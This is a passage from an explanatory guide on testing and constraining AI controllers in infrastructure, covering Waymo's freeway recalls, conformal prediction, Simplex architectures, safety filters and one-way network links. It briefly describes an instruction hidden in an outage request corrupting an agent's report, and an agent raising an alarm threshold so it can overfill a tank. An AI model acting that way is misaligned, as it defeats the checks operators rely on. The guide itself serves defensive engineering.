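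An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that the cars crash much less often than people do in the places and conditions where the cars have been driving.

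Mileage data provide little evidence about rare events that affect the whole fleet. A human driver's mistake usually involves one car, but Waymo's cars share software, so a faulty update or an intrusion could affect all of them on the same day. For such events, it is more accurate to count each day of operation as one trial than each mile. If a fleet ran for 1,000 days without such an event, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about one event a year. Doubling the number of cars would double the miles but would not lower this bound.

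A single bad update could also cancel the entire reduction in injury crashes if it caused 841 of them in one day. Some fleet-wide failures hardly appear in crash statistics, as when Waymo cars stopped in the streets during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

### Tests that come closer to operation

CISA and its partners recommend testing in stages. Operators should start on equipment built for testing, where simple simulations allow quick changes, and then move to more realistic systems that include real hardware. Only after enough of this testing should the AI system go into production, and then for further tests. Marchesini and colleagues suggest another step for grid control, running the software alongside the existing system without letting it control anything. For the town's pumping software, the whole sequence might be:

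1. Test it on old records and a simple simulation of the tank, including heatwaves and pump failures.
2. Connect it to a real PLC while a computer simulates the tank and pump. This arrangement, called hardware in the loop, can reveal late messages or a PLC that expects litres instead of cubic metres.
3. Give it live readings and record the pumping rates it would have chosen, while the existing system runs the pump.
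4. Let it control the pump within narrow limits, with an operator watching and the old controls ready to take over.

Running the software in parallel, without acting on its decisions, exposes it to real drift and real sensor faults at little risk. But a year without a failure is only 365 daily trials, which at 95% confidence is still consistent with a true rate of about three failures a year. If the year had five heatwave mornings, the failure rate on such mornings could be as high as 45%. Parallel running also doesn't test how the software handles the results of its own decisions. For instance, if it would have issued an appeal to save water, nobody learns how residents would have responded.

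Fault injection creates the rare conditions on purpose. Engineers can freeze the level reading at 60%, delay messages or cut the link to the tank for six hours. They should try this on the simulated tank first, since a mistake on the real one could leave the town without water. The test should measure whether the tank stays above its fire reserve and how long staff take to notice the fault, as well as the forecast error. Combining faults is also worthwhile, because a storm can raise demand and break a radio link on the same night.

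Testers in an attack exercise should know how the detector works and get another chance to beat it after each fix, so they can adapt. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) takes a step in this direction by using an updated version of the BATADAL data, in which the attacks are not concealed, and testing its own ways of hiding them. CISA and its partners also recommend regular attack exercises, and want operators to know how many false alarms to expect for each real alarm.

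When a team tries to break a system and fails, the result does not give a failure rate, because the team's attempts were not a random sample. The team can still report how much access and time it had. A utility learns more from a report that three specialists with the detector's code tried for two weeks and could not break it than from a 99% detection rate on a fixed list of attacks.

### What the EU AI Act requires

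The EU AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 15 requires such systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup plans. Developers must also take appropriate measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. If a system keeps learning in use, developers must limit the risk that its biased outputs will distort what it learns next.

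The Act requires developers to test against measures and thresholds they set in advance, but it doesn't specify a failure rate or a number of trials. Its preamble also says that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, so many of the attack detectors that researchers test on SWaT would probably fall outside this category. The town's demand forecast would be covered only if it served a safety function, such as protecting the fire reserve.

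The Act originally applied these duties to infrastructure from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so developers and utilities should check the current legal text for the date.

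## Recognising when a model is outside the conditions it can handle

No test covers every condition a system will meet, so a system in service needs a way to detect conditions it can't handle. Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but in 2026 they repeatedly failed to detect such conditions on freeways.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day.

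According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. An update improved recognition, gave construction zones more weight, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures in advance and made more remote assistance available. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, although *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return in late July.

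Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, as Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports from the recall filing. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents of cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The three later cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates that entry to 5 November, before the update, but according to the filing, it happened afterwards.

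In a separate incident, a car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The DMV found that this posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

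Waymo said the US 101 entries had caused no collisions or injuries, and called them "largely isolated incidents". Eleven entries in 40 days, after a recall for much the same fault, are hard to call isolated. However, a failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy for the first, which concerned closed freeway lanes. The second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November. Federal investigators are also examining whether an earlier update failed to stop the cars from passing stopped school buses, since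 most of the violations came after it.

### Rules about conditions

An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which an automated system is meant to work. For a car, it might specify the area, types of road, speeds and weather. Before Waymo can resume its freeway service, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles within their domain.

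Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. A car can determine from its map and position whether it is on a freeway, but to follow a rule against driving in closed lanes, it has to recognise the closure. A fleet that met 500 closures in a month and recognised 99% of them would still enter about five, however strictly the software applied the rule. The ban on all freeways reduces Waymo's service more than a ban on closed lanes would, but the cars can follow it without recognising closures.

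Software can recognise a hazard and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross "and proceeded at reduced speed". As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

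With that remedy, the car gets the information from outside and no longer has to judge the water itself. California's driverless-car rules, updated on 28 April (California State Assembly, 2026), take a similar approach to emergencies. Officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must not enter, and any car already inside must leave (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). This works only if someone declares the zone in time and the message reaches the cars. The Phoenix closures were planned, so a list could have included them, but a list is unlikely to include a patrol car that starts slowing traffic.

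The town with the water tank could write a similar set of conditions for its demand forecast, and each would need its own check.

| Condition | Source of the check | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature between 0 and 30°C, the range in the training data | Weather service | The weather forecast is wrong |
| Level sensor working | Comparison with the flow meter and pump | One faulty PLC reports for all of them |
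| No festival or other large event | Calendar kept by staff | Nobody adds the event |

If a check cannot run, the software should treat the condition as unmet. Otherwise a broken weather feed would look the same as a mild day.

### Signals of doubt about a single case

Nobody can list every condition in advance, so engineers also check the model's own calculations for signs that a forecast is uncertain. Unlike drift detection, which needs a run of errors, this check requires the software to assess whether a single forecast can be trusted before the outcome is known.

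**Predicted probability** is the simplest sign. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a pump is failing as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-s)), where s = 2 × (vibration - 3)

and that every pump in its training data vibrated at between 1 and 5 millimetres a second. At 3 the model gives 50%, and at 5 it gives 98%. At 10 it gives 99.9999%, although it has no data anywhere near 10 and the likeliest explanation may be a loose sensor. The formula simply extends the trend it learned. Many neural networks also become more confident as inputs move far away from their training data.

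Engineers can calibrate a model on past cases so that about 90% of the predictions it rates at 90% turn out to be correct, but this match can disappear on new cases. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured a large mismatch in language models in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of very hard expert questions. OpenAI's o1 answered fewer than one in ten correctly, and its stated confidence typically differed from its accuracy by more than 80 percentage points. The researchers had selected questions that leading models got wrong, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary work, and newer models answer many more of the test's questions correctly. The result still matters for agents that review outage requests, because a model's stated confidence may be least reliable on the most unusual requests.

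**Disagreement among models** is another sign that a model is outside the conditions it can handle. Engineers train several models on different samples of the data, or from different starting points, and compare their forecasts. The forecasts should agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce, because each model fills the gap differently.

The software measures a new input's **distance from the training data**, for example in standard deviations, without using the forecast. It should consider variables such as temperature and month together, because 25°C and January may each be common in the records even if the town has never had a January day that warm.

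The table shows how the last two signs might look on three mornings in the town.

| Morning | Forecasts from five models | Temperature's distance from average | Actual demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Tuesday | 1,490 to 1,510 | 0.3 standard deviations | 1,500 |
| Heatwave | 1,500 to 2,000 | 3.2 standard deviations | 2,100 |
| Mild Tuesday after new housing opens | 1,490 to 1,510 | 0.3 standard deviations | 1,800 |

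Both signs give a warning in the heatwave, although even the highest of the five forecasts is too low. Neither gives a warning after the new housing opens, because the inputs are ordinary and all five models were trained on the same outdated records. The French load models likewise gave similar forecasts during the 2020 lockdown, all of them too high.

A distance check can also raise needless alarms, because an input may be unusual in a way that doesn't affect the answer. It gives little protection against an attacker who makes small coordinated changes, because every reading stays close to normal.

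### Conformal prediction

None of these signs tells the operator how large the error might be. Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into an interval around its next forecast, and it works with any model. In its simplest form, the town would proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 99 past mornings that the model did not train on.
2. Forecast each one and record the size of the error, ignoring its sign.
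3. Choose the share of misses to allow, α. For 90% coverage, α = 0.10.
4. Sort the errors and take number (99 + 1) × (1 - α), which is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 60 cubic metres.
5. Report the next forecast as 1,500 plus or minus 60.

The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the next morning is the same kind of morning as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, because a model with large past errors gets a wide interval.

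The argument requires the 100 mornings to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing those errors. Infrastructure data often break this assumption because demand grows, the seasons change, and a hot day usually follows another hot day.

Even with exchangeable data, the 90% coverage is an average over all mornings. The true value may fall outside the interval on about 36 mornings a year, and these could include all five in the heatwave.

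Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the interval after every outcome:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α - err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate and α_t is the level used at step t. The error indicator err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit), and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.10, γ = 0.05 and a starting level of 0.10, a miss lowers the level to 0.055, so the next interval is wider, with a target coverage of 94.5%. A hit instead raises the level from 0.10 to 0.105, so the next interval is slightly narrower. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the method tends towards one miss in ten.

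The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, exchangeable or not. If α_t falls below zero, the method reports an unlimited interval, which cannot miss, so α_t rises again and can never fall below -0.045. Adding up the updates shows that the number of misses can exceed one-tenth of the mornings by at most (0.10 + 0.045) / 0.05 = 2.9. A year of 365 mornings can therefore have at most 39 misses.

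The guarantee doesn't cover when the misses will happen. The three-day storm closed the town's schools and offices and cut the morning peak from 1,500 cubic metres to 1,180. Suppose the forecast stays at 1,500 and the utility keeps using the same 99 past errors, the largest of which is 110.

| Morning | Level α_t | Interval around the forecast | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, day 1 | 0.100 | ±60 | 320 | Miss |
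| Storm, day 2 | 0.055 | ±75 | 320 | Miss |
| Storm, day 3 | 0.010 | ±110 | 320 | Miss |
| Schools reopen | -0.035 | Unlimited | 0 | Hit |

During the storm, none of the method's intervals contains the actual value. For nine mornings afterwards, the method reports unlimited intervals, which always contain the actual value but give no useful information. Adding each new error to the list would make the interval wide enough by the third day of the storm, but the first two intervals would still miss the actual value. A larger γ would make the method react faster, but it would also make the intervals less steady in normal weather.

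PJM's forecasts from January 2026 suggest how adaptive prediction intervals would work on a real grid. Errors in November averaged 1.17%, so if they were roughly normally distributed, a 90% interval would have been about ±2.4%. After the 7.65% error on 27 January, one adaptive step would have widened the interval to about ±2.8%, which was still too narrow to cover the next day's error of 5.41%.

Over longer periods, the adaptive method has worked well on energy data. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (Zaffran, Féron and colleagues, 2022) applied it to day-ahead electricity prices in France. The study combined versions with different values of γ, giving more weight to those that had recently done well, so nobody had to choose γ in advance. The combined method stayed close to its coverage target without making the intervals uselessly wide. But the test year was 2019, before the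 pandemic and the energy crisis, and good average coverage that year is little evidence of how the method would have performed in the first days of either.

### Letting uncertainty change the decision

Displaying an interval protects people only if the interval changes what the system does. In the town, it could change how much water the utility pumps. Suppose each extra cubic metre costs $0.10 in electricity, and the utility puts the cost of each cubic metre missing from the fire reserve at $1.90. It should keep adding water until the next cubic metre has only a 5% chance of being needed, because the expected saving (0.05 × $1.90) then equals the expected waste (0.95 × $0.10).

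If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 cubic metres, the town should plan to finish the morning with 66 cubic metres above its fire reserve. If the standard deviation rises to 150, it needs 247. The usual plan leaves 20, so the town needs another 227. Running the pump overnight at its full rate of 200 cubic metres an hour adds 80 and fills the tank. The other 147 would take about 45 minutes of pumping after six, when electricity is more expensive.

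This works only if the software reports more uncertainty when its predictions become less reliable. If it still reports a standard deviation of 40 in a heatwave, the town will hold 66 extra and face a shortfall of 600.

A self-driving car can respond to uncertainty by slowing down. Suppose it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs about 85 metres to stop from 65 mph, and about 44 from 45 mph. If dust hides the cones until the car is 60 metres away, it can stop in time only at the lower speed. Waymo's June update applied this idea by slowing cars when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Slowing down is less useful when entering at any speed is dangerous, as with the flooded road.

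Sometimes the best response is for the model to abstain and pass the case to a fallback, such as a human operator. Suppose a bad pumping plan costs a town $3,000 on average, and having an operator make the plan costs $60. If operators never make bad plans, the model should abstain whenever its own plan has more than a 2% chance of being bad ($60 / $3,000). If operators make a bad plan 1% of the time, using one costs $90 on average ($60 plus 1% of $3,000), and the threshold rises to 3%.

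That calculation treats each case separately, but doubtful cases tend to arrive together. A regional utility might have 40 such tanks and one operator, who can plan six of them in an evening. On a normal night the software abstains on two. In a heatwave it abstains on 30, which leaves 24 tanks without a plan. If the software then uses its own doubtful plans for those 24, abstaining has not helped them. Raising the threshold so that it abstains on only six would make the workload manageable, but the other 24 doubtful plans would still go ahead without review. Driverless fleets can overload their remote staff in the same way.

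The utility should therefore size the fallback for the heatwave rather than for an average night. It could have the operator control the six tanks where a mistake would do the most harm, and apply a cautious standing rule to the rest, such as filling every tank by six o'clock. The rule would waste electricity, but it can run all 24 tanks at once because it needs no forecast or operator.

Waymo's withdrawal from freeways is abstention on a much larger scale. Its fallback, city streets, had enough capacity that Waymo still provided more than half a million trips a week, though some passengers had longer journeys.

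## Limiting what an AI controller can command

Abstention works only if the software recognises a case it can't handle. Engineers can add a protection that doesn't depend on this by putting a simpler component between the AI and the equipment. This component changes or blocks any command that would break a fixed limit. The limit holds as long as the component works, even if the AI is too complicated to verify.

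Fighter aircraft already use this idea, with a human pilot in the AI's place. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to calculate whether there was still room to pull up, so it didn't need to diagnose the pilot.

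### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha. The table shows its four parts for a tank that holds 1,000 cubic metres, half as much as the town's tank.

| Part | Role | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller | Performs well but is too complex to verify | A learned pump scheduler |
| Backup controller | Performs adequately, and engineers have verified it | A fixed routine that slows the pump to a stop |
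| Monitor | Tracks the system and predicts where a command would take it | Level readings and a volume calculation |
| Switching rule | Determines which controller is in charge | The backup takes over at a set level |

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with two sorting programs, a slow, verified one and a fast, unverified one. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items. If it finishes on time and a quick check shows that the list is in order, the system uses its answer. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

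A pump command is harder to check than a sorted list because the best command may be unknown. Simplex therefore checks only whether the backup controller could still handle the state that the command leads to. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, complex controller for normal flight and a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second one can handle.

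The guarantee holds only if faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the backup or the monitor, and if the backup always runs in time. An AI scheduler that shares a computer with its backup could violate both conditions by crashing the machine.

### When the backup has to take over

A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour has not yet hit anything, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to separate the states a system is allowed to be in from the smaller set in which it is safe. Engineers call a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system within its limits from that state on. The switch to the backup has to happen while the state is still recoverable.

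*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the switching point, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the system could move between two checks. For the tank, the calculation has four steps:

1. The pump delivers at most 120 cubic metres an hour and customers use at least 20, so the volume rises by at most 100 an hour.
2. The backup takes 15 minutes to stop the pump, because a sudden stop would send a pressure surge through the pipes. Counting the full rate throughout, the tank could gain another 25, so the highest recoverable volume is 975.
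3. The monitor checks every six minutes, in which time the tank could gain 10.
4. The backup must therefore take over at 965.

If the backup took over at 990, the tank could reach 1,015 and overflow, even though its level was within the limit at the switch.

Returning control to the AI also needs a rule. If the AI regained control as soon as the volume dropped below 965, it could push the volume back up, and control would switch back and forth repeatedly. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the backup to stay in charge long enough to stabilise the system. The tank's operators could get a similar effect by returning control only when the volume has fallen to 900.

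The backup is also hard to verify in many systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, used checks while the system runs instead of verifying the backup in advance. They proved their design safe, and it prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally issued unsafe commands. The checks need computing time at every step, and a small controller at a pumping station may not have enough.

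### A safety filter on the tank

A safety filter corrects individual commands instead of handing over control. Suppose the tank holds 940 cubic metres and the AI requests an inflow of 120 for the next hour. If x is the volume now, u the inflow and w the water used, the volume an hour later is

x_next = x + u - w

Use could be as low as 20, so the tank stays within 1,000 only if

u ≤ 1,000 - x + 20

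With x = 940, the limit is 80, and the filter cuts the request from 120 to 80. A request for 60 would go through unchanged. (This version assumes that the pump changes speed at once. A slower pump needs an extra margin, like the one in the switching rule.)

The filter depends on an accurate level reading. If a fault or an attacker makes the sensor falsely show 840, the limit becomes 180.

| True volume | Sensor reading | Limit on inflow | Inflow after filtering 120 | Volume an hour later, if use is 20 |
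|---|---|---|---|---|
| 940 | 940 | 80 | 80 | 1,000 |
| 940 | 840 | 180 | 120 | 1,040, so 40 overflows |

An independent high-level switch, such as a float that cuts the pump's power at 980 cubic metres, prevents the overflow. At 100 cubic metres an hour, the water reaches that level in 24 minutes. The sudden stop causes the pressure surge that the backup routine avoids, but this is acceptable for a last resort. The float must not depend on the level sensor or the PLC, or the same false reading could disable it.

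### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function extends the tank's rule to systems with many variables. It is a function h(x) of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe region and negative outside. For the tank, h(x) = 1,000 - x, the room left. At every step, the filter requires

h(x_next) ≥ (1 - γ) × h(x)

where γ is between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, the right-hand side can't be negative, so h never becomes negative and the system never leaves the safe region.

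The parameter γ sets how fast the system may approach its limit. With γ = 1, the tank may use up all its remaining room in an hour, so the inflow limit is again 80. With γ = 0.5, it may use up only half, so at least 30 must remain and the inflow may be at most 50. The tank then fills more slowly, but the pump delivers less water while electricity is cheap.

When several commands are unsafe together, the filter has to choose which to change. It usually takes the safe combination closest to the request:

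u* = the u that minimises ‖u - u_req‖², among those that meet the limits

Mathematicians call this a projection onto the set of safe actions. For a single limit of the form b·u ≤ c, it has an exact solution:

u* = u_req - b × max(0, b·u_req - c) / ‖b‖²

Suppose two pumps fill the tank, the AI requests 70 from one and 50 from the other, and the total may not exceed 80. Then b = (1, 1) and c = 80. The requested total of 120 is 40 too high and ‖b‖² = 2, so each pump delivers 20 less than the AI requested, which gives 50 and 30.

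Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, built such a filter for power grids. It adjusts generator settings to keep frequency within its band and voltage between 95% and 105% of normal. They simulated it on two standard test grids and combined it with a separate calculation that encloses every path the system could take. If none of those paths leaves the safe region, the grid is certified as safe for the disturbances considered. This guarantee was calculated for a load increase of 2%, which is smaller than the 5% to 20% increases used in the filter's own tests.

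A filter that considers only the next step may intervene late and sharply. Predictive filters plan several steps ahead but apply only the first step. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the plan must end in a state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely, and that the usual method needs an accurate model and a lot of computing. Looking ahead can also reduce interference with the controller. In a simulated collision-avoidance task, the filter in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) made corrections with about half the total size of those made by an ordinary barrier filter.

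### Checking that the grid survives a failure

Grid operators have long limited their own decisions in a similar way. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must be able to lose any one component, such as a line or a generator, without overloading the rest.

In the triangle of substations, substation 1 sends out 50 megawatts, 20 on line 1–2 and 30 on line 1–3. If each line can carry 45, a filter that checks only present flows would allow this. But if either line trips, the other has to carry all 50. The N-1 rule therefore limits substation 1 to 45 megawatts, and a generator at substation 3 has to supply the other five. If that generator's power costs $30 more per megawatt-hour, the precaution costs $150 an hour.

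*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) applies this check to a learned agent in the grid-control contest series. The agent proposes its ten best actions. The software simulates each one with all lines in service and then with each line removed in turn, and picks the action with the least severe worst case. With 200 lines, one decision takes about 2,000 simulations. If every action leads to an overload in some case, the software checks only the intact grid. The check also omits one line, because losing it always sets off a cascade of failures within three time steps. These exceptions prevent the check from sometimes rejecting every action, but they weaken it when the grid is already in trouble.

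The rule also assumes that failures come one at a time. Losing any two lines of the triangle cuts off a substation, and an attacker or a storm can take out both in the same minute.

### Experiments with filtered controllers

Recent experiments suggest that filters prevent most violations of the limits they enforce, often without making the controller perform worse. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a filtered learning controller on six simulated tasks. The controller did not break a limit that the filter protected in any run. On one drone-tracking task it scored 213, while two controllers trained with penalties for violations scored 192 and 204. On a simpler version of that task, it committed 5.7 violations per 1,000 steps during training, compared with 13.8 and 24.5 for the other two.

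But the filtered controller broke limits on speed, angle and rate of turn that its designers had not built into the filter. The penalty-trained controllers never broke these limits, because their penalties covered every limit. The comparison also doesn't show how much the filter reduced performance, because both of the other controllers also gave up some performance for safety.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) compared controllers with and without a filter on a simulated 14-bus grid. The filter simulated each command one step ahead. If the command would overload a line, the filter replaced it with no action. Each run was limited to 200 steps.

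| | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filtered, with a controller that chooses broader goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps survived, normal conditions | 164 | 188 | Not reported |
| Steps survived after a line outage | 50 | 158 | 200 |
| Peak line loading after an outage | 121% | 114% | 85% |
| Commands rejected per run after an outage | 0 | 23.6 | 0.25 |

In normal conditions, the filter also raised the controller's average score from 1,820 to 2,412. After an outage, it tripled survival but did not keep the lines within their limits, probably because taking no action can't relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded. The third controller did much better and hardly needed the filter, so a filter can't replace a good controller. On a larger grid, the unfiltered controller survived every run, and the version with only a filter had slightly higher peak loading (91% against 88%). The evidence is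 weak because each test had only about 20 runs and the paper describes some of its controllers inconsistently.

Tests on water tanks and a car also support limiting an AI controller's commands. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), software learned to control three connected water tanks whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. One level fell to 44.8% without a safety layer, but adding the layer kept all three within the limits for about 2,000 seconds. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a test of a safety filter on a real car while a person tried to race it round an oval track. The filter slowed the car before the bends and corrected the steering, and the car stayed on the track throughout. Each decision took about three milliseconds, which is fast enough for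 driving.

### Protection and access that the AI cannot change

A limit gives little protection if the AI, or someone who has taken control of it, can edit the limit. The float switch avoids this problem because it has no software to edit. Protective relays on power lines should not accept settings from a learned controller, and the key switch on a PLC can block changes to the PLC's program.

Restricting connections gives further protection. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the operational network pushes data out to the AI and no outside system has a standing connection back in. A one-way link can enforce this physically, using an optical fibre with a transmitter at the operational end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder who took over a forecasting model on the office network could not send commands to a pump through that link.

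A one-way link that carries data from the plant to an AI model prevents the model from sending commands back, so it suits forecasts and advice better than control. Someone has to enter the model's result by hand, or it has to return through a separate, narrow channel. For example, a town's water utility could build a gateway that accepts one number an hour, a pumping rate between 0 and 200 cubic metres an hour, and discards everything else. An attacker could still send a bad rate within that range, but could not use the gateway to send a new program to the programmable logic controller (PLC) that runs the pumps.

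Some equipment now comes with AI features that need an internet connection, which would undo this separation. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product can work without an internet connection, and to insist on being able to switch off its AI features.

Agents need equally narrow permissions. An agent that reviews outage requests has to read the requests and procedures and write a report. It doesn't need permission to approve requests, edit procedures or open breakers, and without that permission, an instruction hidden in a request could at worst corrupt the report. CISA and its partners also want the AI's actions logged under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them from those of staff.

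The agencies advise limiting active control without a human in the loop, which suits slow decisions such as a night's pumping plan. Where AI rewrites the control logic, they suggest that safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the system's state trigger human intervention. They also suggest that software thresholds can move from fixed set points towards anomaly detection as an operator gains experience. This might catch subtler faults, but it would put another learned model in place of a rule that anyone can check. Operators can easily keep the fixed set points as a backstop.

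### How the limits can fail

The tank's filter assumes that customers always use at least 20 cubic metres an hour. If a contractor closes the outlet main for repairs, use drops to zero, and the permitted inflow of 80 takes the tank to 1,020. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model. Engineers can plan for a worse case by assuming no use at all, which would lower the limit to 60. But a jammed valve or a broken pump can change the system in ways they did not plan for, and the backup may then fail along with the filter.

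Two protections that share a sensor can be little better than one. Suppose the filter fails to stop one dangerous request in 1,000 and the float switch fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail for one dangerous request in 100,000. But if every filter failure comes from a bad level reading and the switch relies on the same reading, both fail for one in 1,000, so the switch adds no protection. A separate float also needs regular testing, because otherwise nobody would notice if it rusted in place.

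A filter that looks only one hour ahead can approve every command until no safe one is left. Suppose the tank must keep 200 cubic metres for fires, customers use 200 an hour from six to nine in the morning, and the pump can deliver 120 an hour. Overnight, the AI saves electricity by letting the volume fall to 300. The filter approves every step until seven, because each hour ends above 200. Even with the pump at full power, the tank holds 220 at seven and will hold only 140 at eight. It needed at least 440 at six to keep the fire reserve until nine.

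The filter could enforce that figure, but it would then need an estimate of the morning's demand, and a learned forecast would bring back the weakness the filter was meant to guard against. Using the highest demand on record is safer but requires more pumping. When a filter runs out of safe commands, it can only reduce the damage. Albustami and colleagues designed their filter to break a limit by as little as possible, with a penalty for each violation. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) put a filter on a learned steering controller for an electric car. When the car started up to 4.2 metres off its path, the filter intervened often but could not prevent every departure from the permitted corridor.

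Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, dealt with the same problem for rooftop water tanks. They measure risk by how far the water strays from a safe level and how hard the pumps work. Their software calculates what a trusted conventional controller would have done, and requires that

total risk so far + reserve ≤ (1 + λ) × the trusted controller's total risk

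With λ = 0.2, the learned controller may take up to 20% more risk than the trusted one. Without the reserve, it could use up its allowance and have no permitted action in the next hour. The reserve grows with the gap between the actual water level and the level the trusted controller would have reached. Yang and colleagues proved that, with a large enough reserve, the trusted controller's action is always permitted. They also proved that a fixed blend of the two controllers gives no such protection, however little weight the learned one has, because its advice can be arbitrarily bad. But the guarantee is relative, so if the trusted controller handles a burst main badly, the learned one may do slightly worse.

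Setting λ close to zero makes the system safer by this measure but leaves little room to save energy. Tight limits can also endanger the service. If engineers capped the tank at 400 cubic metres to prevent overflow, it could not hold the 440 it needs at six, and the town would use part of its fire reserve every morning.

Commands that are individually harmless can do damage together. Suppose two AI controllers each run a pump that fills the tank, and each has its own filter. At 940 cubic metres, each filter allows 80, so the tank receives 160 and would reach 1,080. A single filter that checks both requests would prevent this, but it might not detect a pump that starts 30 times in a night. Each start keeps the water within its limits, but the repeated starts overheat the motor. An agent with permission to adjust both alarm levels and pumping rates could raise the alarm level and then overfill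 the tank.

Engineers can have the filter track past commands, for example to allow no more than four pump starts an hour. They can also split sensitive permissions between agents so that no single agent can both cause a problem and silence the alarm. But they have to anticipate each harmful combination of commands or permissions, and a cap on pump starts could stop the AI from restarting a pump during a fire.

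## Keeping a reduced service going when the plan fails

A filter can be left with no safe command, and a model that abstains leaves the decision to something else. The service then depends on its degraded modes, which are planned ways of running with less information, capacity or automation. Engineers can order these modes from full automation down to a safe stop and decide in advance when to switch between them.

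### A ladder for the water tank

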